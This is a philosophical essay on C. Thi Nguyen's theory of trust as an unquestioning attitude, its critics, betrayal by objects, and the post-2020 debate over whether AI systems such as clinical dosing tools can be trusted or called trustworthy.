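Hieronymi also denies that a doubtful faller fully trusts the group, and calls what such a person does *entrusting*. She compares it to a case in which two people have agreed to meet for dinner to plan an event. One learns that the other's friends are celebrating a promotion that evening at his favourite restaurant, and begins to doubt that he will keep the appointment. She turns up anyway, and when he arrives she tells him that she decided to come despite her doubt. He could reasonably be more bothered by her doubt than impressed by her decision.

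Hieronymi and Nguyen disagree about a different faller, who weighs things up, concludes that the group will catch her, and still feels afraid. Hieronymi thinks this person fully trusts the group. She believes they will catch her, regards her fear as irrational, and overcomes it by reminding herself that people always catch one another in this game. Nguyen's novice climber reassures herself about the rope in much the same way, and he thinks she does not yet fully trust it. In a footnote, Hieronymi writes that someone who rehearses the evidence like this is addressing "the part of you that does not trust", which favours Nguyen's description.

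Nguyen could also have replied, more simply, that Holton's faller already trusts the people she relies on in one sense and is still learning to trust them unquestioningly. He accepts that there is another, agent-directed form of trust, and she may have it, since she holds them responsible for catching her and would feel betrayed if they stepped aside. This reply fits his view that there are two forms of trust better than saying that her case lies at the edge of trust.

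### Whether the definition covers too much

Nguyen spends less time on whether people could have the attitude he describes without trusting anything. Some possible cases involve things people never think about. Someone who has never wondered whether a footbridge in another country is sound is not a counterexample to his definition, because she has no disposition to deflect questions about the bridge. If she read that it had cracks, she would take the report seriously.

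The Eiffel Tower is a harder case. Most people take it for granted that the tower will be standing tomorrow and would brush aside a suggestion that it might not be. They seem to have both dispositions, and so to meet the definition of trusting the tower to stand. But few of them depend on it for anything, so it sounds wrong to say that they trust it. The definition leaves out reliance, although Nguyen says elsewhere in the paper that trusting something means relying on it while putting its reliability out of mind. If the definition required reliance, most people would not count as trusting the tower, though those about to climb it might.

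Nguyen's definition implies that a detective can trust a suspect to lie. She might be so certain he will lie about where he left his car that it never occurs to her that he might tell the truth. She would dismiss the idea if a colleague raised it, and she sends her officers everywhere except the street he names. She relies on his lying without questioning it, so she meets the definition. People do say "trust him to lie", but usually as a joke. Holton's confidence trickster raises the same problem if he is so sure of his victim that he never wonders whether she will hand over the money.

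Nguyen's definition of trust in sources of information helps with the detective's case. She accepts nothing that the suspect tells her about the car, so she clearly does not trust him as a source on that subject. Nguyen also says that trust usually concerns a thing's functions, and lying is not a suspect's function in any ordinary sense. But he applies his account to the ground and to trees, whose functions seem to be whatever people use them for. By that standard, lying might count as the suspect's function, because the detective uses his lies. Nguyen may have a better answer in his explanation of how objects can betray us, where he says that people treat what they trust as part of their own functioning. However, neither of his definitions includes that further condition.

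### Anxious and therapeutic trust

Other cases suggest that the definition leaves out some real trust. A nervous passenger might grip the armrests throughout a flight without asking whether the plane will stay in the air. Nguyen sometimes describes trust as the absence of questioning and sometimes as the absence of worry, but this passenger worries without questioning. The definition is more plausible if only questioning matters. Friedman's work on inquiry suggests that treating a question as open is a particular kind of attitude, and that a person can be frightened without having it. But if every noise makes the passenger wonder what is wrong with the engine, she is questioning the plane and trusts it less.

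Therapeutic trust, the kind meant to make someone more trustworthy, is a harder case. In *Therapeutic trust*, Carter (2022) describes relatives who leave their house and pets for a weekend with a 16-year-old nephew who has no record of responsibility, even though a dependable friend is available. They hope the nephew will prove responsible. For Hieronymi, this is again less than full trust, and the nephew could fairly complain that his relatives don't really trust him. Carter answers that the nephew could just as fairly thank them for trusting him before they believed in him.

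Karen Frost-Arnold's 2014 theory of trust has something in common with Nguyen's. For Frost-Arnold, trusting someone to do something means accepting, when making plans, that they will do it. A person can accept this without believing it, as long as she doesn't believe they will fail, so the theory allows for therapeutic trust. Carter objects that a parent who lends a teenager the car for the weekend and buys extra insurance still trusts the teenager, even though the parent is planning for the possibility that the car won't come back safely.

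Keren would probably disagree, since he thinks that people who trust decline to take precautions. Carter suspects that this holds only for taking someone's word, where looking for other evidence defeats the purpose. Elsewhere, Carter separates precautions that limit the damage if someone fails, such as insurance, from precautions that make failure less likely, such as hiring people to accompany the teenager.

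Nguyen's definition handles the insurance fairly well because it concerns the parent's continuing dispositions, not what she did beforehand. If she buys the policy on Friday and then doesn't think about the car until Sunday evening, she may well have the unquestioning attitude for the weekend. Most drivers have insurance and still trust their brakes. But if she calls every two hours to ask about the car, she does not have that attitude.

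Many parents in this position would be somewhere in between. They would spend the weekend wondering about the car but stop themselves from calling, because a call would show the teenager that they had no faith in him. This looks like one of Holton's resolutions, since they intend not to interfere and also intend not to let their anxiety change that. But they never accept that the car will come back safely, so by Nguyen's definition they do not trust the teenager to return it.

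Nguyen claims to describe only one form of trust, so he can leave such parents for the agent-directed accounts to explain. But those accounts have trouble with them too. In 2004, Jones proposed that people who trust therapeutically think the other person ought to come through, instead of being optimistic that they will. Carter points out that people often think this in ordinary cases as well. Someone with an injured arm who trusts a reliable friend to throw a life vest to a drowning swimmer thinks the friend ought to throw it. Carter adds that a doubtful parent can still be optimistic, for example by dwelling on the teenager's good qualities. He concludes that therapeutic trust comes in two kinds governed by different norms, and that earlier theories went wrong by treating it as one thing. If so, Nguyen's difficulty with these parents is not a strong reason to prefer an agent-directed account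 to his.

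## Betrayal by objects and the integration of tools into our thinking

A climber whose rope snaps cannot say that it broke a promise or wished her ill, so by the betrayal test she seems only to have relied on it. Coliva rejects the test, but Nguyen keeps it and argues that when some objects fail us, our reaction is close enough to feeling betrayed to show that we trusted them. He places betrayal by objects and betrayal by people in one larger class and tries to find what they share, though he doesn't think that a rope can betray a climber in exactly the way a friend can, or that it deserves moral criticism.

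### Whether talk of betrayal is only a metaphor

Nguyen looked outside philosophy for books that describe trusting objects. A guide to trail running tells runners not to trust stiles, wooden bridges or the churned-up ground beside them. A sociologist writes that soldiers at war cannot trust the ground they walk on or the air they breathe. After an earthquake, Betty Berzon wrote that betrayal by the ground "feels like the ultimate treachery" and that she took weeks to regain her equilibrium.

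These people could stop relying on the ground unthinkingly, but they still had to rely on it. The runner has to step somewhere, and Berzon still had to live in her house. The comparison supports Nguyen's claim that people can have an attitude to objects that goes beyond reliance, and it would do so even if nobody had used the word "betrayal".

Whether the word is accurate is harder to settle. Viehoff explains that defenders of agent-directed accounts can interpret such talk in two ways. People may be speaking metaphorically, like a lecturer who says his laptop loves to crash while he teaches, or they may really be attributing abilities to an object that it lacks.

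Nguyen says that these expressions don't sound metaphorical to him, and suggests that they sound odd to philosophers partly because most philosophers have led "pretty cushy lives". But he accepts that comparing how the phrases sound to different people won't settle the question. His better reply is that even a metaphor needs explaining. People speak of betrayal after an earthquake, and he wants to know what relationship with the ground could produce such a sharp reaction.

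In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *A Different Way of Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen*, Nguyen said that he doesn't care exactly which word people use, and that the reaction is "not quite moral". If the reaction only resembles betrayal, then objects pass only a test that resembles Baier's betrayal test. To show that this is more than a loose comparison, Nguyen has to explain why the reaction is reasonable and how it differs from strong disappointment.

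### From failing memory to failing tools

Nguyen's first examples are parts of ourselves. Someone whose memory starts to go, or whose hand stops moving as she intends, may feel angry and betrayed. Her memory never made a commitment to her, has no good will toward her, and is too simple to notice that she is counting on it. The agent-directed theories can't explain her reaction, yet it doesn't seem confused.

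On Nguyen's account, she had been using her memory as part of how she thinks, and it has stopped working that way. Memory is held to a standard set by its function within the whole person, so it can fail without any wrongdoing. Nguyen calls her reaction alienation, in the everyday sense of finding that something you took to be part of yourself no longer works as part of you. He regards alienation as a type of betrayal, or at least as something close to it.

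Things outside the body can work the same way. Someone who feels her way with a walking stick attends to the pavement at its tip and hardly notices the stick in her hand. Nguyen also mentions musical instruments, wheelchairs, cars and smartphones. Even the ground contributes to walking, which is easy only while the ground stays still. He argues that if such things can function like parts of us, their failure can justify the same kind of reaction as the failure of a hand.

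This argument justifies alienation better than it justifies reproach. A pianist whose hand begins to shake has lost some control over her own actions, and it makes sense for that to disturb her more than a cancelled concert would. Nguyen goes further and says it is appropriate to reproach one's own parts when they fail. But people usually reproach someone who could answer, apologise or do better next time. A hand can do none of these things, so it is unclear what the pianist's reproach would add to her distress.

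Nguyen also argues that commitment is a poor guide to when people feel betrayed. He depends on his university's payroll staff to respond to his needs, and on the people who make Apple's laptops to keep their commitments. If they let him down, he might be furious, but he wouldn't feel betrayed. He thinks we feel betrayed by those we work with closely, or by something we were trying to make part of ourselves. This fits the case of the journal editor who felt betrayed by an author, because the two were working together.

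### The integrative stance

Nguyen thinks that besides Holton's participant stance, from which people hold one another responsible, there is an integrative stance, which we take toward things we treat as parts of ourselves or of a whole we belong to. These include our hands and memories, and also teammates, fellow employees and fellow citizens. The payroll staff are a difficult case for this view, since they are Nguyen's fellow employees. He would presumably say that he works less closely with them than with his immediate colleagues, which makes betrayal a matter of degree.

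Nguyen uses the stance to explain why some objects seem to betray us and others don't. He is deeply annoyed if a bookshelf collapses, but he reacts much more sharply if his car's steering suddenly fails, because he had been using the steering almost as an extension of himself. Hawley agrees about shelves on the grounds that they have no commitments, but that reason applies just as well to steering. Danger might explain the difference, since failed steering can kill the driver. But nobody is in danger in Nguyen's other examples, where a phone scrolls at random or the files on a computer desktop rearrange themselves.

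By the same reasoning, two clinicians could react differently when a dosing tool gives them the same wrong dose. One uses the tool twice a year and would probably be annoyed. The other prescribes with it all day and no longer thinks of choosing a dose as a separate step, so its failure would disrupt the way she works.

The shelf is more of a problem for Nguyen than he admits. Most people put books on a shelf without asking whether it will hold them, and would dismiss the question if someone raised it. So they meet his definition of trusting the shelf, yet by his own account they don't feel betrayed when it falls. An unquestioning attitude is not enough, then, to produce the reaction he treats as a sign of trust. He could say that people trust their shelves but have hardly integrated them, though he would then have to give up the idea that people feel betrayed whenever trust fails. Or he could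 make integration part of his definition of trust, in which case people don't trust their shelves.

Nguyen also contrasts the ground with the weather. Farmers depend on the weather and may be profoundly disappointed when it fails them, but he has seen little talk of the weather betraying them. He suggests that we don't try to integrate the weather or the flowers in a garden because they clearly have some agency of their own, while the ground seems simple and a smartphone seems designed to do what we want. Crediting the weather with agency is strange in an argument about objects that are not agents. His account allows the simpler explanation that farmers keep watching the sky and changing their plans, so they never form the unquestioning attitude that betrayal requires.

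### Why integration needs an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen's argument connecting integration with not questioning begins with past decisions, which people normally act on without deliberating again. A man who decides in the morning to cook a chicken stir-fry buys the ingredients that evening without reconsidering. Edward Hinchman explains this as trust in one's past self, and thinks this trust binds a person together as one agent over time.

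The man also has to trust his memory of the decision. Nguyen takes from Tyler Burge the idea that memory preserves a past conclusion along with the force it had when the person reached it. For example, a mathematician who proved a lemma last month can build on it today even if she has forgotten the proof. Without relying on memory this way, people could not complete a chain of reasoning too long to hold in mind. But if the proof contained a mistake, she will build on the mistake too.

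Nguyen thinks that trust gives outside sources the same access to our thinking that memory has. If his spouse shouts that their child has got hold of a knife, he starts running without first considering how reliable she is. He describes this as deferring to deliberation done elsewhere. Benjamin McMyler holds a similar view, but he requires the speaker to take responsibility for what she tells the hearer. Nguyen doesn't, so a hiker on dangerous ground can trust a stranger ahead by stepping exactly where she steps, even if she doesn't know he is there.

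Nguyen's fullest example is a shopping list he and his spouse keep in a shared online document. Each adds items when they notice something running low, and whoever is at the shop buys everything on the list. He doesn't try to remember who added what, or wonder whether one of them forgot to update it. In trusting the list, he trusts his spouse, his own past self, the software and their routine for keeping it up to date. His spouse can therefore change his plans directly by typing a word. Google, which runs the software, could also change them by adding or deleting items, and mistakes in the list can affect them in the same way.

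The comparison with memory supports Nguyen's argument more strongly for some things than for others. Everyone has to trust memory, because anyone who checks a long calculation has to remember which steps she has already checked. A clinician, however, can check a tool's recommended dose against a printed table without trusting the tool, though this takes time. Hinchman and Burge help to show that a person must leave some of her own faculties unquestioned, but they show only that leaving a dosing tool unquestioned would be quicker, not that it is necessary.

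### Why a weak claim about tools is enough

Some philosophers, including Andy Clark, have defended the extended mind thesis, which holds that an external object can literally become part of someone's mind. The thesis is controversial, and Nguyen says his argument doesn't need it. The argument requires only the more ordinary claim that people can come to experience and use a tool as part of how they think and act.

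This is enough because the reaction Nguyen wants to explain depends on how a person had been using the object, not on where her mind ends. Whether or not the shopping list is literally part of the couple's memory, the partner at the shop acts on it as if remembering. Nguyen also doesn't need to settle a common worry about extended minds, that people would "know" far too much if everything on their phones counted as part of their minds.

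The weaker claim lets Nguyen's critics object that if a phone only feels like part of its owner, her sense of betrayal is understandable but mistaken, like grief over a death that never happened. His best answer is that the integration is real as well as felt. A driver uses the steering to turn the car, so when the steering fails she loses an ability she had a moment ago. Her alienation is a response to that loss, and would be reasonable even if she had never thought of the car as part of herself.

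### Nguyen's proposal about all trust

Trusting a friend and trusting a rope are very different attitudes, but Nguyen thinks it is no accident that we use one word for both. He adapts Simpson's proposal that all our talk of trust descends from a primitive "ur-trust", which is relying on other people to act cooperatively. According to Viehoff, Simpson traced ur-trust to early human needs, such as raising children and finding food and shelter. Nguyen also gives trust a common root, but his is more basic than ur-trust, and he calls it agential integration. He proposes that all trust is an attempt to bring other people or things into one's own agency, or to join with them in a larger one.

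Nguyen supports this with a thought experiment from Jones, who imagined a world in which everyone is moral, fully rational and transparent to everyone else, but nobody acts because another person is counting on them. People there would be safe and could predict one another, but they couldn't directly enlist one another's help in their projects. Jones concluded that trust lets people extend their agency by recruiting other people's. Nguyen agrees, and adds that we can also extend our agency by ceasing to question something. We often do both at once. When we drive, for example, we expect other drivers to be responsive, and we no longer think about them. On this view, betrayal is the typical reaction when either kind of integration fails.

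Jones's world gives less support than Nguyen suggests to the claim that trust in agents and trust in ropes have a common root. Jones stipulated that her world contains no trust, but its inhabitants are so predictable that they could easily stop questioning what the others will do. By Nguyen's definition, the world could then be full of trust. It lacks one way of extending agency, which only people responsive to one another can provide. The example therefore shows only why agent-directed trust is valuable.

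Viehoff raises a related difficulty. Simpson and Jones think that trust exists to manage people's dependence on one another, whereas Nguyen gives it a broader purpose that includes objects. Both starting points are plausible, but each favours its own theory, so someone who doubts that anyone can trust a rope has no reason to accept the broader purpose.

Viehoff also notes that, on accounts like Nguyen's, Kant's neighbours would count as trusting him once they relied on his walks to tell the time without thinking about it. Baier treated this as a standard case of mere reliance. Integration makes the result easier to accept, because a neighbour who had set her whole day by Kant might feel as disoriented when he missed a walk as if her watch had stopped, and still have no complaint against him.

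### Goldberg on designers

When a phone fails, its owner may be angry with the company that made it. In *Epistemically engineered environments*, Goldberg (2017) argues that relying on an instrument differs from relying on a speaker, but can still involve depending on other people. Social practices entitle us to expect certain things of an instrument's designers and makers. If the instrument gives a false reading because they did not meet those expectations, this affects whether a belief based on the reading is justified. Nguyen takes Goldberg's view to imply that someone who feels betrayed by her phone really feels betrayed by its manufacturer.

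Nguyen replies that nobody designed the ground, and that trust in an object is often separate from trust in its maker. A climber deciding whether to use a rope wants to know if it is still sound after years of use, not what its manufacturer intended. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work, and that social media networks have developed in ways their owners did not intend.

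The ground is Nguyen's best example of an object that can betray us. The rope is a weaker example, because Goldberg allows that we may also be entitled to expect people to maintain their instruments, for example by winding their watches. A climber who borrows a rope from a gym may well blame the gym for not replacing it. Machine learning is a weaker example still, because a clinician could reasonably resent a company for selling a dosing tool that it doesn't understand.

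Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis, gives an example in which the maker seems less important. A driver at a junction sees a Tesla signalling a right turn and goes straight ahead, expecting it to turn. The Tesla's windscreen is tinted, so she can't tell whether a person or the Autopilot system is driving. She behaves identically in either case, and Kearns thinks it would be odd if her trust became mere reliance because the driver's seat was empty. He sets the car's designers aside, arguing that they make no causal difference to this particular turn, but this overlooks the fact that their software turns the wheel. Even so, it is hard to believe that her attitude depends on whether a person is driving, since she can't see that.

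Nguyen and Goldberg need not disagree about who is responsible when an object fails. The driver could feel alienated from her broken steering and also blame the manufacturer, since the two reactions have different targets. In the Prindle Institute interview, Nguyen said that nobody has worked out how to assign blame when people build other people's technology into themselves. He thinks the user may deserve some of the blame. If he adopts a bad calendar app without investigating it and then fails to pick up his children, he has let them down by making something unreliable part of himself. A clinician who adopts a dosing tool without investigating it may feel betrayed when it fails, but her patient, who never made the tool part of his own thinking, may reasonably blame her.

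### Tallant's ladder

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees with Nguyen that people really do trust inanimate objects. He thinks cases like trusting a ladder to hold your weight are a problem for theories that leave objects out, but he also thinks this trust is a mistake. According to Viehoff, Tallant's reason is that people who trust a ladder attribute to it features that only agents have. Someone who fully understood ladders would not trust one, except metaphorically.

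This fits some of Nguyen's examples well. He writes that earthquakes are disturbing partly because they suggest that the earth has, "so to speak, a mind of its own", and many of his computing examples involve devices that seem to act on their own. Perhaps people feel betrayed by a wandering mouse pointer because for a moment they treat it as an agent.

Tallant's objection fits the climber less well. Her practice falls don't encourage her to believe that the rope cares about her or has promised to hold her. If she isn't mistaken about the rope, the objection doesn't apply to her unquestioning attitude. It would still be foolish to trust a rotten ladder, but only because of the ladder's condition.

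### Kearns and the despot's aide

Kearns accepts that people can trust objects and thinks an unquestioning attitude may be necessary for trust, but he denies that it is sufficient. His counterexample is an aide who hates the despot he serves. When the despot announces that he will invade a neighbouring country, the aide immediately accepts that he will. The aide has also been so terrorised that he deflects any question about it, even in his own mind. He has both dispositions in Nguyen's definition, but he dreads the invasion, and it sounds wrong to say that he trusts the despot to invade. Kearns concludes that the definition leaves out the positive feeling that usually goes with trust.

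Nguyen could reply that trust often has no particular feeling while things are going well, since an experienced climber doesn't think about her rope. But the aide's case is a problem for Nguyen even if we consider only what happens when the expectation fails. The aide will be relieved if the despot calls off the invasion, whereas a climber won't be relieved if her rope snaps.

Kearns amends the definition in two ways. First, he makes trust relative to a context, so that a person can trust someone to do something in some circumstances but not in others. For instance, after a friend with a new licence drove Kearns's car the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco, Kearns still trusted the friend to drive alone in the suburbs, but not in the city. A context consists of facts about the truster, together with her beliefs about the trustee, the task and how it has gone before. Second,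 he requires the trusted action to be a means to one of the truster's own ends. The aide therefore does not trust the despot, because the invasion serves none of the aide's ends.

The requirement about ends is the more useful change, since Nguyen already limits trust to particular functions and domains. It also excludes the Eiffel Tower, since most people have no plans that depend on it. Kearns takes the idea from Nguyen's remarks about integration, which Nguyen uses to explain why trust is valuable and how we react when it fails. Kearns makes integration a condition of trust, and thinks this also answers the objection that trust in objects is only reliance.

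Even so, someone can meet the condition without having the missing feeling. Suppose the aide plans to escape across the border in the confusion of the invasion. The invasion is now a means to his escape, and he still never questions that it will happen. By Kearns's definition he trusts the despot to invade, though he may dread it as much as before. The detective who relies on her suspect's lies also meets the condition, because the lies help her find the car. Nguyen's integrative stance might exclude both cases, if it requires treating the other person as a fellow part of some whole and not just as something to use. But that requirement would be hard to apply to a rope, because the climber does just use it.

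## The dispute over whether AI systems can be trusted, from 2020

A dosing tool is harder to classify than a rope, because it gives advice that a doctor or pharmacist would otherwise give. Since about 2020, philosophers have argued over whether anyone can trust such a system, and much of the argument is about the phrase "trustworthy AI". In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which preceded the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law. The guidelines are based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means openness about what a system does and why. The seven requirements drawn from these principles include technical robustness, privacy, human oversight and accountability.

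Several philosophers objected to the word "trustworthy", whatever they thought of the requirements. Thomas Metzinger, who had been a member of the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because he thought only humans could be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

### The category-mistake argument

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the critics' argument in three steps before rejecting it:

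1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will toward the person trusting it, or keeps to moral obligations toward them.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to AI systems, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. This makes them different from swindlers, who are untrustworthy.

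Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, makes the argument about medicine. He describes a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do it again. He compares the burglar with a chronically ill patient who is confident that his doctor of 15 years will help with a new pain. Both rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that the burglar trusts the homeowner.

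Hatherley considers several explanations of the difference between trust and reliance. Russell Hardin thought that when we trust someone, we believe she takes our interests into account because they are ours. Baier and Jones appealed to the good will of the person we trust. An AI system meets neither condition because it has no motives. Other philosophers say that trusting someone involves judging that she ought to do what we trust her to do. Hatherley thinks an AI system fails here too, because it cannot be responsible for anything. If a system's misdiagnosis led to an avoidable death, we would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He concludes that we can no more trust an AI system than we can trust the sun to set in the west.

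Hatherley cares whether AI systems can be trusted because he expects them to change the role of doctors. If the systems remained tools like stethoscopes, patients would go on trusting the doctor who interprets the results. But if they became better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors would have to defer to them. Patients would then depend on something they could not trust, and would lose part of what makes their relationship with a doctor valuable. Someone could share this concern but disagree with Hatherley about what "trust" means.

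Mark Ryan's 2020 paper applied the argument to AI in general, or at least to systems built for limited tasks. According to Pedeferri's summary of the paper, *In AI We Trust* (2021), Ryan thinks that a person who trusts someone to do something is confident that they will do it, believes they are competent, is vulnerable to what they do, and may feel betrayed if they fail. Accounts of trust differ over why the person trusting expects the other to act. On what Ryan calls the rational account, the other's motives don't matter. The affective account requires good will, and the normative account requires a commitment to the relationship.

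An AI system could meet the conditions of the rational account, but Ryan thinks that account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict from his record that he will keep doing so, so the rational account implies that they can trust him, which seems wrong.

The example is less convincing when applied to machines. The staff have good reason not to trust their employer, because he would probably treat them badly if the threat of sanctions disappeared. A dosing tool has no contempt for patients that sanctions are holding back, though the company that sells it may have worrying motives. So the example shows that bad motives can undermine trust, but not that trust always requires good ones.

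### From trustworthiness to trust

The argument's conclusion is about trustworthiness, so to show that nobody can trust an AI system, it needs the further premise that people can trust only the kind of thing that could be trustworthy. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) accept something close to this premise. But they also describe trust as an attitude of the person trusting and trustworthiness as a property of whoever or whatever she trusts, and they point out that people can trust what is not trustworthy. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications, and her patients very likely trusted her.

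A defender of the category-mistake argument can reply that Alemi was at least a person, so her patients were wrong about her qualifications but not about what kind of thing she was. Nguyen's account still gives a reason to reject the further premise. If a clinician has stopped questioning a tool's doses, she trusts it, because trust is a matter of her attitude. This would be true even if the tool had no motives and half its doses were wrong.

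Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude separates three questions that people tend to conflate when they discuss "trustworthy AI": whether people can trust AI systems, whether a particular system is trustworthy, and whether people should trust it. Nguyen answers yes to the first and leaves the other two open. So someone who says that a hospital's clinicians trust their dosing tool may be criticising them for not questioning it. Hatherley could accept that the clinicians trust the tool in this sense, and Nguyen could agree with him that the tool has no good will and that nobody should blame it for a death.

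Ryan almost concedes that people can trust AI. Viehoff quotes him as saying that people might be said to trust it, but that this "quasi trust" is misplaced. Ryan's reason is that AI lacks the qualities that trust requires. Like Tallant's objection to trusting ladders, this is a good criticism of a clinician who believes that an AI dosing tool cares about her patients, but not of one who has stopped asking whether its doses are right.

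Hatherley's burglar meets Nguyen's definition of trust if he never wonders whether the homeowner will leave at nine, and so does the detective who is certain her suspect will lie. Someone who finds it absurd to call these cases trust has a reason to prefer an agent-directed account, at least for trust between people.

But agent-directed accounts are less useful to a hospital that tells its staff to rely on a dosing tool without trusting it. In Hatherley's sense of "trust", even a clinician who never checks a dose follows the instruction. In Nguyen's sense, the hospital is telling its staff to keep asking whether the doses are right.

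### Reliance without monitoring

In 2020, Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò proposed an account close to Nguyen's, with AI in mind. Its basic layer is simple trust, which means being willing to rely on a system for some goal and planning to do so without deliberately gathering or processing more information about whether it is up to the task. A physician with a new system starts by watching how well it performs and updating her beliefs about it. She comes to trust it when, after enough good results, she stops doing this and just relies on it.

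The second layer is reflective trust, which Zanotti and colleagues describe as simple trust together with a belief that this trust is justified. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on how people misplace trust and distrust, describes it a little differently, as handing over a decision only after assessing how reliable the system is. The third layer, paradigmatic trust, combines the other two. A physician with paradigmatic trust has stopped assessing the system, and her earlier assessments support stopping.

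Simple trust is enough to show that people can trust AI. The other layers of trust add a judgement that the system deserves to be trusted, and that judgement may be mistaken. For example, a physician might have tested a system carefully on adults and then moved to a children's ward, where she can infer little from her old results.

A person can have simple trust in a tool without having Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. An overworked clinician may plan to use the doses a tool recommends without checking its accuracy, because she has no time, yet still worry about each dose. She seems to have simple trust, but she lacks Nguyen's attitude because she is still asking whether the doses are right. Simple trust is also a plan about information, so it is unclear whether she would still have it if she read the tool's explanation of each dose.

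Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without monitoring them, and question why giving up monitoring should turn reliance into trust. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò can accept that people rely on things with or without monitoring them, and use "simple trust" to mean reliance without monitoring.

That reply leaves open whether the name is a good one. Zanotti and colleagues think this part of the debate soon becomes a clash of intuitions, because philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust before they start comparing theories. Viehoff mentions Emma Gordon's cases in which people seem to trust someone while monitoring whether that person complies. If these are real cases of trust, not every kind of trust requires giving up monitoring, though giving it up could still be what some people mean when they say they trust a machine.

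### Giving a system discretion

Philip Nickel tries to keep the moral side of trust without treating AI systems as moral agents. On his 2022 account, a clinician trusts a system when she is disposed to give it discretion over something that matters, and expects both that it will perform well and that it ought to. For example, she might let it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, a question she would otherwise have answered herself or left unanswered. Her expectation is more than a prediction, because a system that fails to do what it was designed for has fallen short of a standard.

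Nickel assigns the moral obligation to meet that standard to the people who design and develop the system, not to the system itself, and says that the clinician trusts these people through the system. This answers Hatherley's point about blame, because when the system misjudges a patient, the clinician can say that it failed to do its job and hold its developers responsible.

Durán and Pozzi think that this leaves it unclear what the clinician trusts. Viehoff raises a similar problem about betrayal. If the clinician would feel betrayed by the engineers, it seems that she was trusting them all along. Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion and holds that talk about trust in AI is really about trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

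Sutrop's view fits some cases well. A patient who has never heard of the dosing tool can still trust the hospital that bought it. But Durán and Pozzi point out that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns from data will do. Also, after seeing three strange doses for patients with kidney disease, the clinician may start checking every dose for such patients while still thinking that the developers are honest and competent. It is not obvious how to describe this change in her attitude to the tool on Sutrop's view. On Nickel's account, she has taken back some of the tool's discretion, and on Nguyen's, she has started questioning its outputs in one domain.

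### Trustworthiness without motives

Other philosophers reject the first premise of the category-mistake argument. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion treat trustworthiness as a matter of meeting obligations, and they think an artefact's function can give it obligations. On this view, a dosing tool is trustworthy if it is disposed to fulfil its function, which is presumably to recommend safe and effective doses. Kelp and Simion defended their view of trustworthy AI in a 2025 reply to commentators.

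This explains why people think a broken tool has gone wrong and not merely surprised someone. Nguyen says something similar about failing memory. Hatherley would probably say that "obligation" has a different meaning here. He means obligations that someone can be blamed for breaking, and people don't blame a clock for running slow. A second difficulty is that a system's function may not be what its users need. An insurer could build a tool to keep drug costs down, and the tool could do this perfectly while worsening patients' treatment. Patients would not regard it as trustworthy unless its function included looking after their health.

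Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* that if a norm requires someone to do something, people are entitled by default to trust her to do it. They need no positive reason, as long as nothing counts against trusting her. Even if functions create norms, this default would not extend to every dosing tool that clinicians use, because norms do more to make people reliable than to make tools reliable. A pharmacist who knows that she must check prescriptions has a motive to check them, but a tool isn't aware of what it is supposed to do. A norm can make the tool more reliable only through the people who build, test and regulate it, so a hospital would need some reason to think that they had done their jobs.

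Zanotti and colleagues start by asking what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for, because they think it is a mistake to choose a theory of trust between people and then try to fit AI into it. They answer that the notion covers ethical requirements beyond performance. One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer from images. Such systems had matched or outperformed doctors in tests, but some worked significantly worse on dark skin. It can also be impossible to reconstruct how a system reached a diagnosis, or to say who is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong.

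They therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require reliability and an ethical element that gives the person trusting some reassurance when she is vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. When someone climbs an old ladder that a colleague is holding, this reassurance comes from the colleague's moral obligation not to let him fall on purpose. With an AI system, it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Because this notion of trust in AI doesn't depend on motives, the category-mistake argument doesn't apply to it.

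The skin cancer example is not the best support for this proposal, because software that misses cancers on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. An accurate system that ignores patients' wishes or leaks their records would be a clearer example of one that is reliable but not trustworthy. Zanotti and colleagues also mainly describe what a system and its use should be like, rather than its users' attitude. A clinician could check every output of a system that met all the European requirements, or unquestioningly follow one that met none. Someone could therefore accept both their proposal, which helps determine whether a system is trustworthy, and Nguyen's, which helps determine whether a person is trusting it.

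### Reliability and the reasons for trusting

Durán and Pozzi think philosophers should settle how to establish an AI system's reliability before asking whether anyone can trust it in a moral sense. They don't claim that trust is only a matter of reliability. In their survey, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as responsibility or good will, and they think each attempt to supply that factor for AI leaves problems unsolved.

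One way to establish that a system is reliable is transparency, which means revealing enough of how it works to justify believing its outputs. Developers often do this with a second program that interprets the first. But the second program could be biased or leave out something important, so it may need a third program to interpret it, and so on. At some point people have to accept one of these programs on other grounds, or find one simple enough for a person to inspect.

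The other approach, which Durán helped to develop, is computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's output if it comes from a process that reliably produces scientifically valid results, without anyone having to look inside the system. The three kinds of evidence for this reliability are the system's technical performance, the scientific knowledge and practices behind it, and whether its results survive debate among researchers. When a machine-learning company's system suggested the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, for example, other researchers warned that it might increase the risk of certain infections. The team behind the suggestion agreed to be cautious about recommending it for the patients most at risk.

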